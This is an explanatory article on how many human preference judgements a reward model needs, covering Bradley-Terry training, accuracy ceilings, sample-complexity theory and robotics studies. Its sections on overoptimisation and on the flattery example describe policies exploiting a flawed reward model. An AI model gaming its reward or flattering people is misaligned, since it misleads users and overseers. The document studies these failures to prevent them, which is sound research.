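# How many human preference judgements a reward model needs, and how presentation format affects them

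## How human choices become a reward model

A reward model is a program that predicts, as a single number, how good people would find a piece of AI behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or two seconds of a robot's walk. Developers train it on human choices, in which a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. After training on enough of these choices, the reward model can score behaviour that nobody has looked at. Developers then use the scores to train a second system, called the policy, which is the language model or agent they want to improve. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

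People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would reward doing it well. Having a person grade everything the robot does would not work either, because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice. A reward model trained on a modest number of human choices can grade all that practice instead. The number needed depends on how much information each choice provides and on what counts as a good reward model.

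### From screen to dataset

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example of a comparison. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator sees both and picks A, which adds one row to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

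In real projects, annotators do more than choose between two outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model at the AI company OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, their annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then compared the two summaries, marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The training formula used only which summary they preferred. Christiano and colleagues showed annotators pairs of video clips, called segments, that lasted one to two seconds, and annotators usually answered within three to five seconds. They could pick a clip, call the two equal or say that they could not compare them. A tie was recorded as half a choice for each clip, and pairs marked "cannot compare" were left out of the dataset.

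Presentation format means the medium, layout and length of the comparison shown to an annotator, and the information that accompanies it. For example, the same two robot runs could be shown as short clips or as full recordings with a description of the task. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the design of these interfaces more an art than a science, since few people have studied the effects of small changes.

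### The Bradley-Terry model

A choice names a winner, while a reward model outputs a number, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any gap between scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero into 50%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss, averaged over the dataset:

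loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score gap | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored output | Loss if the annotator does so | Loss if the annotator picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 0.5 means odds of e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. Stiennon and colleagues interpret their scores this way.

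Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, which means it predicts a 62% chance that an annotator will pick A. If the annotator picks B, B's score should rise and A's should fall by 0.62 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, B goes to 0.56 and A to 0.94, and the predicted chance of A being picked drops to 59%. If the annotator had picked A, A's score would have risen and B's fallen by only 0.04, because the correction is smaller when the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability.

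The reward model is a neural network. For text, it is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Each training step changes the network's weights, which shifts the scores of other outputs as well as the two being compared. If B's score rises, so does the score of an answer about rainbows that resembles B. A few thousand choices can therefore inform the scores of millions of outputs, but they can also make those scores wrong.

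The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and developers have to set one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs until the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Both outputs in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions. This means that a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe is little evidence of which is the better piece of work.

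Real choices can violate the formula's assumption about how people choose. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the target of training in such cases is the set of scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. In this example, if every pair is compared equally often, the three scores are equal and every prediction is 50%, however many comparisons are collected. People also make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This capped predictions at 95%, however large the gap between scores.

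### Comparisons, votes and annotators

An answer to an A-or-B question carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes for robot learning. Most answers carry less. If the reward model correctly gives A an 88% chance of being chosen, the answer can carry only about half a bit on average. The model therefore learns less from a typical comparison as it improves. A comparison between a clip and itself carries no information about the scores, even though the annotator's answer is unpredictable.

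Each comparison provides at most one bit, so even well-known datasets contain little information. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released come to at most about eight kilobytes. A network with billions of parameters can learn from so little largely because it starts as a language model, whose weights already encode a great deal about good and bad prose.

Some published dataset sizes count comparisons, and others count votes. A comparison is a pair of outputs, and a vote is one annotator's choice between them, so a comparison can have several votes. Thirty thousand votes can cover 30,000 comparisons once, or 10,000 comparisons three times to make each recorded winner more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one vote per comparison to cover more material, although the majority of three votes matched the researchers' own choices more often than single votes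 did (77% against 72%).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports its reward model's training data in a third unit, prompts, of which there were 33,000. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36, and the total must lie between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. A ranking of nine answers holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate choices could hold. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data, so the team switched to processing all comparisons from a prompt together.

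The number of annotators matters separately from the number of comparisons. The InstructGPT project hired about 40 contractors, and more comparisons from the same people would still reflect only their judgement.

### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on which measure researchers use to judge it. They use four: held-out accuracy, correlation with a known true reward, the quality of a policy trained on the reward model, and the point at which overoptimisation begins.

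Measuring held-out accuracy takes fewer resources than other ways of testing a reward model. Developers set some human choices aside, train on the rest, and measure how often the model gives the higher score to the output the person chose in the set-aside comparisons. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Perfect accuracy is usually out of reach because annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators would choose A in a comparison, the best a reward model can do is predict A, which will match 80% of the votes. On a test set with one vote per comparison, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of annotators in the majority. If every true score gap in the test set were 0.5, a reward model with exactly the right scores would reach 62% accuracy.

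Inter-annotator agreement is easy to measure but can understate this ceiling. In the 80% case, two annotators drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, well below the ceiling. If average agreement on two-way choices is a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The lower value holds when annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and the higher value holds when every comparison is equally contentious. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling for a reward model predicting one such annotator's vote is somewhere between 73% and 84%.

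*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, assumes that all judgements are equally difficult. For judgements with three possible answers, it uses the 71.7% agreement between people to calculate a ceiling of 83.9%. The assumption can make the ceiling too high, but here the same calculation also predicted quite closely how often all the annotators would agree.

Testing against a majority instead of a single vote changes the accuracy ceiling again. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, has five votes per comparison. On average, a single designer agrees with the majority 74.1% of the time, though this figure is slightly high because the majority includes the designer's own vote. A predictor that was always right when the panel had a clear preference, and guessed when it was split, would score 76.7%. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on its data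 as suspect, most likely because test answers leaked into training.

Annotator disagreement sets the same ceiling whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience. Clearer instructions can reduce the noise, but they will not make people with different values agree, and a majority vote only hides their disagreement. Some disagreement also helps to show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 62–38 split implies a reward gap of about 0.5 between the two responses.

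Experiments with simulated labels also have an accuracy ceiling, which the researchers set. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a program simulates the annotator and picks the truly better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true score gap. It errs most on close pairs, as people plausibly do. It picks at random when β is zero and almost never errs when β is very large, so an accuracy figure from such an experiment is hard to interpret without knowing β.

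### Three measures beyond accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. Correlation with a known true reward also depends on whether large differences in quality get large differences in score, and it is unaffected by the scores' arbitrary zero point. A video game's points can serve as the true reward, and in language experiments a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human annotators, can do the same. In ordinary use there is no known true reward, which is why people turned to reward models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual alternative, which is to train a policy on the reward model and judge what the policy produces. This third measure is closest to what developers care about, but it is expensive and noisy. Because human approval is used for both training and testing,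 it also misses mistakes that annotators make consistently.

High accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. A reward model can rank all outputs correctly but give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, with wide gaps only for outputs the policy almost never produces. The policy then changes very slowly during training. The minimum time to a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. The proof comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, but experiments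 on language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n sampling, the mildest use, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a stronger use, is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy itself. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each in turn served as the gold reward model for the other nine, so all of the quality judgements were simulated. The ranking of reward models by accuracy and their ranking by resulting policy had a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would be a perfect match.

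Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a similar split with a different kind of label. Their test asks a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four (guessing earns 25%). The labels come mostly from correctness checks by programs, AI judges and the researchers, and none come from preference votes. Across 113 reward models, the test score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on other benchmarks. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the score separated the poor ones from the rest, but reward models scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. Some high scorers did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. If that pattern holds, buying more comparisons to improve an already decent reward model may raise its accuracy without improving the policy.

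The fourth measure is how hard one can train a policy against the reward model before its outputs get worse. During training, the policy drifts towards outputs unlike any that annotators compared. The reward model's scores are unreliable there, and training favours outputs that it scores too highly. Past some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against an early reward model improved summaries, as rated by human judges, but heavy training made them worse. Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy can behave very differently when policies are trained against them. A dataset large enough for picking the best of a few answers may therefore be too small for a long training run.

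## What statistical theory says about the number of comparisons

The simplest problem is to work out how many votes it takes to settle which of two outputs is better. The answer is also a basis for estimating how many votes much larger problems need.

### Settling one pair

If the true scores of two summaries differ by 0.5, then under the Bradley-Terry model 62% of annotators prefer the better one. A single vote is therefore wrong 38% of the time, a majority of three 32%, and a majority of five 28%, so small panels help only a little.

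The number of votes needed for a 5% error follows from a short calculation. The share of votes that go to the better summary averages p = 0.622. With n votes, the share varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.485/√n. The majority is wrong when the share drops below one half, which is 0.122 below the average. A normal distribution falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so n has to satisfy

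0.122 = 1.645 × 0.485/√n,

which gives about 43 votes.

When the score gap Δ is small, it moves the preference probability about Δ/4 away from one half. The same calculation then gives n ≈ 10.8/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Score gap | Share preferring the better output | Votes for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 0.25 | 56% | about 173 |
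| 0.5 | 62% | about 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 |

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys algorithms that learn by comparing two options at a time. It measures the difficulty of such problems by how far the preference probability is from one half, and notes that at exactly one half no finite number of votes can determine which option is better. The algorithms usually rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guarantee without the normal approximation. At a 62% preference, it takes 100 votes to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. These guarantees are often loose by a factor of two or more, so how the required number of votes grows is more informative than its exact value. They also assume that every vote is an independent draw with the same probability, which is not true when annotators are tired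 or careless.

The pairs closest in score need the most votes, but choosing wrongly between them does the least harm. If the gap is 0.1, picking the wrong summary loses only 0.1 of score. Many of the algorithms in the survey are therefore designed to find an option within a set tolerance of the best, without separating options that are nearly equal.

### Ranking a list

With a hundred summaries, the choice of which pairs to compare affects whether the votes can determine the scores. Suppose annotators compare fifty summaries from one model with each other, and fifty from a second model with each other, but never compare summaries across the two groups. Adding 5 to every score in the first group changes no predicted choice, so even unlimited votes on these pairs could not show which group is better. Statisticians draw such data as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two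 items that annotators compared. The votes can determine the scores only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every item to every other.

The shape of a connected graph also affects the error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve when the pairs are fixed in advance. Suppose there are m items, and n votes are spread evenly over the compared pairs. If annotators compare every item with every other, or compare all of them with one central item (a star), the squared error summed over all items is of order m²/n. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error is at least of order m³/n.

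Chains give imprecise estimates because errors add up along them. With 100 items of nearly equal quality and 9,900 votes, a chain and a star each have 99 lines, so each line gets 100 votes and the gap between its two items has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. Two outer items of the star are two lines apart, so the error in the gap between them is 0.2 × √2, or 0.28. The two ends of the chain are 99 lines apart, so the error is 0.2 × √99, or 2.0. Spreading the votes over all 4,950 pairs, two votes each, gives an error of 0.2 between any two items, even though we can learn almost nothing about a pair from its two votes alone.

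A "barbell" is as bad as a chain in the worst case. It has two groups, with every possible comparison inside each group and a single pair linking them. With 100 items and 9,900 votes, the linking pair gets about four votes, and those four are the only evidence about which group is better. A developer who compares an old model's outputs mostly with each other, and a new model's outputs mostly with each other, builds something close to a barbell.

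Comparing every pair is unnecessary. Shah and colleagues showed that an expander, a graph that links each item to only a few others but leaves no group weakly attached to the rest, also reaches the m²/n rate. The error per item is then m/n, so with a well-designed set of comparisons, the number of votes needed per item for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the list.

The theory predicted the results of human votes reasonably well. Shah and colleagues recruited 140 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk for each of three tasks, which were judging the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs, and distances between American cities. They assigned each worker at random to one of five graph shapes and estimated the scores from five workers at a time. Comparing every pair gave the best results overall and the chain gave the worst. Because the tasks had right answers,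 the researchers could measure the error, but this also makes the tasks unlike most judgements of AI outputs.

A constant number of votes per item is still too many for a language model, because it rarely writes the same answer twice. Scores for a fixed list of answers can't be used to rate new ones.

### Learning weights instead of scores

A reward model can score new outputs because it relies on properties that outputs share. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of d features:

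r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_d f_d(x).

For a summary, the features might be its length, its number of factual errors and the share of the post's main points that it covers. A vote on any pair of summaries is evidence about the weights, which apply to every other summary too.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case under the Bradley-Terry model. Their result for ordinary training is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

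error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, with one vote each. The error here is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted score gap, taken over the pairs in the dataset. It falls as the square root of d/n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The demand for confidence adds little: going from 90% to 99.9% certainty raises log(1/δ) by 4.6, the equivalent of about five extra features.

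The constant C grows quickly with the range of possible scores, because when nearly all annotators prefer the same output, it is easy to tell which output is better but hard to measure the gap between the two scores. If 98% of annotators prefer one output, the gap is about 4, and measuring it to a given precision takes about 14 times as many votes as measuring a gap near zero.

When most comparisons are close, a standard large-sample calculation puts the typical error at about 2√(d/n). To get the order of a typical pair wrong only 5% of the time when its gap is 0.5, the model needs an error of about 0.3, and solving for n gives about 43 × d. The 43 votes that settle one pair have become 43 comparisons per feature:

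| | 5 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for a 5% error at a gap of 0.5 | about 215 | about 215,000 |
| Comparisons to halve the error in the gap | about 860 | about 860,000 |

With 43 votes on each pair, a developer could order five pairs using the 215 votes. A five-feature reward model trained on one vote for each of 215 different pairs can order any number of new pairs about as reliably, provided that the new pairs resemble the training pairs and the five features determine the reward.

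The variety of outputs also limits how much a reward model can learn from comparisons. Fifty outputs differ from each other in at most 49 independent directions, so votes on them cannot determine 5,000 separate weights, however many annotators take part. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies datasets that use the same N items in many comparisons. For d normally distributed features, it proves that about dN log³N/ε² comparisons are enough to learn the relative weights within an error of ε, as long as N is at least of order d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Together, these conditions make the guaranteed number grow roughly as d². This is an upper limit for one very simple estimation method, and the proof does not show that so many comparisons are necessary.

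When annotators rank several answers to a prompt, n can be the number of rankings instead. Zhu and colleagues proved that the d/n rate also holds when developers split each ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. With enough data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more precise than splitting it. In their simulations with three features, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors, and the advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than of four.

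### Coverage

The theorem measures error as an average over the pairs that annotators saw. Training pushes a policy toward the highest-scoring outputs, which may differ from the outputs in those pairs in ways that no comparison tested. Zhu and colleagues constructed a small example in which this mismatch makes the policy perform badly however large the dataset is.

Their example has four possible outputs and abstract features, but flattery and clarity can stand in for the two that matter. Suppose flattery has a true weight of −1 and clarity a true weight of 0.1:

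| Output | True score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and clear | −0.9 | n − 1, all against flattering and unclear |
| Flattering and unclear | −1 | n − 1 as above, and 1 against plain and unclear |
| Plain and unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Plain and clear | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison tests flattery, and annotators prefer the flattering output in it with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If they do, the best fit to the data gives flattery a positive weight, and a policy that picks the top-scoring output will flatter and lose at least one point of true reward. Another million comparisons between the two flattering outputs would measure the value of clarity very precisely but leave the 27% risk unchanged.

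The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analysed is called pessimism. Instead of using the best estimate of the weights, the developer judges each policy by the lowest average reward that is still consistent with the data. In the example, the weight on flattery is very uncertain, so flattering outputs get a low pessimistic score and the policy avoids them. When the comparisons vary in every feature direction, the guarantee for the resulting policy is

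loss ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × Λ.

The loss is the gap in true reward between this policy and the best possible one. The factor Λ, which expresses the coverage condition, measures how far the features of the best outputs lie from a chosen reference point, relative to how much the compared pairs varied in the same direction. The guarantee is useful only if Λ is modest. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve a loss of lower order than Λ√(d/n) in the worst case, so the number of comparisons needed grows with both d and Λ².

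For instance, suppose a feature that matters for the best outputs differs in only 1% of the compared pairs. In that feature's direction, Λ is ten times what it would be if the feature differed in every pair. The same guarantee therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons, since only one vote in 100 carries any information about the feature. Choosing pairs that differ in poorly covered directions is one form of active selection.

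Zhu and colleagues simulated their four-output example with 10 to 500 labels, 100 times at each size. With ordinary training, the error on the compared pairs shrank as expected, but the policy did not become good. With pessimism, the policy's loss shrank towards zero. Exact pessimism is impractical for a neural network, but developers of language models commonly penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a justification for that penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy near outputs that the comparisons cover.

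### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extended the analysis beyond weighted sums, to any family of reward models with bounded scores, including neural networks. They asked how often the trained model puts two test outputs in the right order. If the true gap between the outputs is larger than the error in the estimated gap, the order must be right. This leads to a lower limit on accuracy, which holds for every positive k:

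accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true gap is at least k) − D × complexity/(k² × λ).

The first term depends on the margin, which is the size of the true gaps. In the second term, D is a constant, and the complexity reflects how flexible the family of models is and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. λ is the connectivity between the training comparisons and the test outputs. For any two reward models in the family, we can divide how much their score gaps differ on the training pairs by how much their scores differ on the test outputs, and λ is the smallest such ratio. If two models agree on every training pair but disagree on the test outputs, λ is zero and we cannot tell from the data which model is right.

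This definition connects the earlier results. For a list of items, λ is proportional to a number that Shah and colleagues used to describe how well connected a comparison graph is. For a weighted sum of features, λ plays the same role as the coverage condition. The added generality weakens the guarantee, with squared error typically falling as 1/√n rather than the 1/n in the result for weighted sums.

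Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea with simulated labels on 16 items, using a small neural network as the true reward. Spreading the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons but made little difference when there were many. They also varied how good the rejected outputs were. When almost all of them were very bad, or almost all very good, connectivity was low and accuracy was poor. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, as one would expect from a worst-case measure. Multiplying all the true scores by a constant widened the margins but lowered the connectivity. In that test, improving the choice of pairs helped only when the margins were already wide.

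They also compared four public preference datasets, training on 10,000 comparisons from each. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from Reddit discussions, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The test comparisons came from UltraFeedback, with simulated labels from another reward model.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
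| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of comparisons, accuracy varied by eight percentage points across the four datasets. SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that connectivity matters separately from margin size. But PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Four datasets and one test set are also weak evidence for a formula, and the dataset that scored highest had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test set.

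More comparisons do not reduce the part of the error that comes from the Bradley-Terry model itself. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one set of preferences that fitted the model and another that did not, designed so that training should produce the same scores for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the expected scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fitted the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for those that did not.

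When the statistical model is false, the choice of pairs also changes what the reward model learns. In the earlier example of circular preferences (60% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), equal numbers of votes on every pair gave three equal scores. If nobody compares C with A, training scores A 0.41 above B and B 0.41 above C. The reward model then predicts that 69% of people prefer A to C, when 60% actually prefer C. More votes on the same two pairs make this prediction more precise but do not correct it.

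Pukdee and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry model holds whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are generated independently of each other. This suggests a way to spot datasets that the model may not fit, such as those whose good answers are edited versions of the bad ones and so depend heavily on them.

### How many features a neural network has

If d were the number of parameters in a network, the rule of 43 comparisons per feature would mean that a reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 344 billion comparisons. Tens or hundreds of thousands are enough in practice because a pretrained language model already has most of the features, such as whether an answer is polite or on topic, and the comparisons are mainly needed to set the weight of each feature.

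Zhu and colleagues' theory treats the features as fixed outputs of a pretrained model's last layer, so only the weights on them are learned. Pukdee and colleagues did the same when they tested public datasets with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose last layer outputs 4,096 numbers. With d at about 4,000, the rule of thumb gives some 176,000 comparisons, yet 10,000 were enough for accuracies of 74% to 82%. One likely reason is that many test pairs have gaps wider than 0.5. Another is that the features of meaningful text overlap heavily, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so answers meaningfully differ in fewer directions than there are features.

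Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite an even more extreme case, in which researchers trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among 80 images, which make only 3,160 different pairs. On test images the network reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning it scored a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one 92% of the time.

Most developers adjust the whole network when training a reward model, so the features change too. For rewards that are not weighted sums of fixed features, Zhu and colleagues proved an error bound with a term that does not vanish however many comparisons there are, and they left removing it as an open problem. The broader result of Pukdee and colleagues covers networks whose features change, but its constants are too loose to give a useful estimate of how many comparisons a task needs. In practice, developers have to estimate that number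 by training on datasets of several sizes and measuring how fast the error falls.

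## What tens to thousands of comparisons can teach robots and game agents

In robotics, the number of comparisons needed depends largely on how much of the reward the designers write in advance. If they choose a few features and leave only the weights to be learned, six comparisons can be enough. If the reward model starts as a blank neural network, the same kind of task can take hundreds or thousands. Roboticists accept this extra effort because people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a robot may be awkward to steer or have too many joints for a person to control well.

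### Six comparisons

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the fewest comparisons. It tested two tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the comparisons only have to reveal the weights. In the first, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and the four features are the length of the path and how much of it passes over fruit, accessories and electronics. In the second, a delivery robot chooses a route through a street network, and the five features are the length of the route and the distances it covers on paving, grass, asphalt and concrete.

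The software keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. It draws several very different sets of weights from this distribution, plans the best path for each, and shows the person the two paths whose comparison should narrow the distribution most. After each answer, it raises the probability of the weights that predicted it. The software can also rearrange the objects on the simulated table or change the street surfaces, since no pair of paths over a table without electronics can reveal how much a person minds coffee passing over a laptop.

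Twenty-five people answered six comparisons per task with this method and six more with each of two alternatives. The researchers told them to prefer behaviour that kept the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, then measured how well the learned reward correlated with a reward that encoded those instructions.

| How the software generated the paths | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, streets |
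|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the path it currently rated best | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant except over random paths on the table task.

Six answers can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, but they were enough to reach a correlation of 0.97 because the true reward was easy to approximate. Electronics had a true weight of −2 and path length −1, while fruit and accessories had only −0.1 each. If all four features varied equally, a reward that penalised only electronics would have a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward. The street task had more surfaces to tell apart, and in tests with simulated users it took about 16 comparisons.

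The rule of thumb of 43 comparisons per feature gives 172 for the table task, but it assumes mostly close pairs and noisy choices. CRED builds pairs that differ in informative ways. Its participants also had a clear instruction to follow, so the study measured how well people can convey a goal they have been given. Preferences people have never put into words may take more comparisons to learn.

### A hundred comparisons and one learned feature

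If people care about something missing from the designers' list of features, more comparisons cannot reveal it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to learn a missing feature from the comparisons themselves. They showed 15 licensed drivers a simulated road on which one car changes lanes near another. Each driver compared 100 pairs of paths for the second car, choosing one path from each pair, and then judged a standard test set of 75 more pairs.

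The basic reward model had four hand-written features for lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The researchers then added a fifth, computed by a small neural network from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. They trained the network on 70 of each driver's comparisons and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs.

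The fifth feature raised held-out accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features already predicted best. With 75 test comparisons and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so the smallest gains could be luck, but luck is much less likely to explain gains for 14 of the 15 drivers.

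The network had about 600 parameters, far more than the 70 comparisons used to train it. It could still learn something useful because the designers gave it only four inputs, all relevant to driving, and it only had to improve a reward that already worked fairly well. Adding more learned features brought no significant improvement.

### Learning a reward without features

Christiano and colleagues removed the list of features altogether. Their method, which later work still builds on, runs three processes at the same time:

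1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of segments from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to an annotator.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, which changes the rewards used in step 1.

The reward model scores every moment of behaviour separately. To predict a choice between two segments, it adds up the scores within each and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. In the robot tasks, a segment contained 15 to 60 moments. A vote does not show which of them mattered, so the reward model has to learn this from many overlapping examples. This is one reason it needs far more comparisons than a model with four known features.

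The timing of the comparisons also matters. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them showed an untrained policy moving at random, and these gave the policy an initial direction. The rest arrived throughout training, so they covered new behaviour as the policy discovered it. They arrived at a falling rate, which had halved after two million steps.

Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the goal from the simulators. Ending an episode when the robot falls over, for example, reveals that falling matters, so they made episodes continue. They blacked out the score on the game screens too. But the annotators had explicit instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. As in the CRED study, people were conveying a goal that someone else had already stated.

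In eight simulated robot tasks, the method used 700 human comparisons per task and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The reward model was a general neural network, but the rewards it had to learn were simple formulas involving distances, positions and speeds. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game for seven Atari games, where the reward model had to work from raw pixels. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

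Results varied by game. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or approach a policy trained on the game's own score. In Seaquest and Qbert, policies trained on simulated labels eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up. With human comparisons, the Qbert policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

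Human comparisons were usually somewhat less useful than simulated labels. In the robot tasks, they were between half as efficient and equally efficient. In most of the games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 3,300 simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be due to annotators' mistakes, inconsistency between annotators, and uneven working hours, which concentrated the comparisons on a narrow range of behaviour. The ratios are rough because each human result comes from one training run, while each simulated result is an average of three or five runs.

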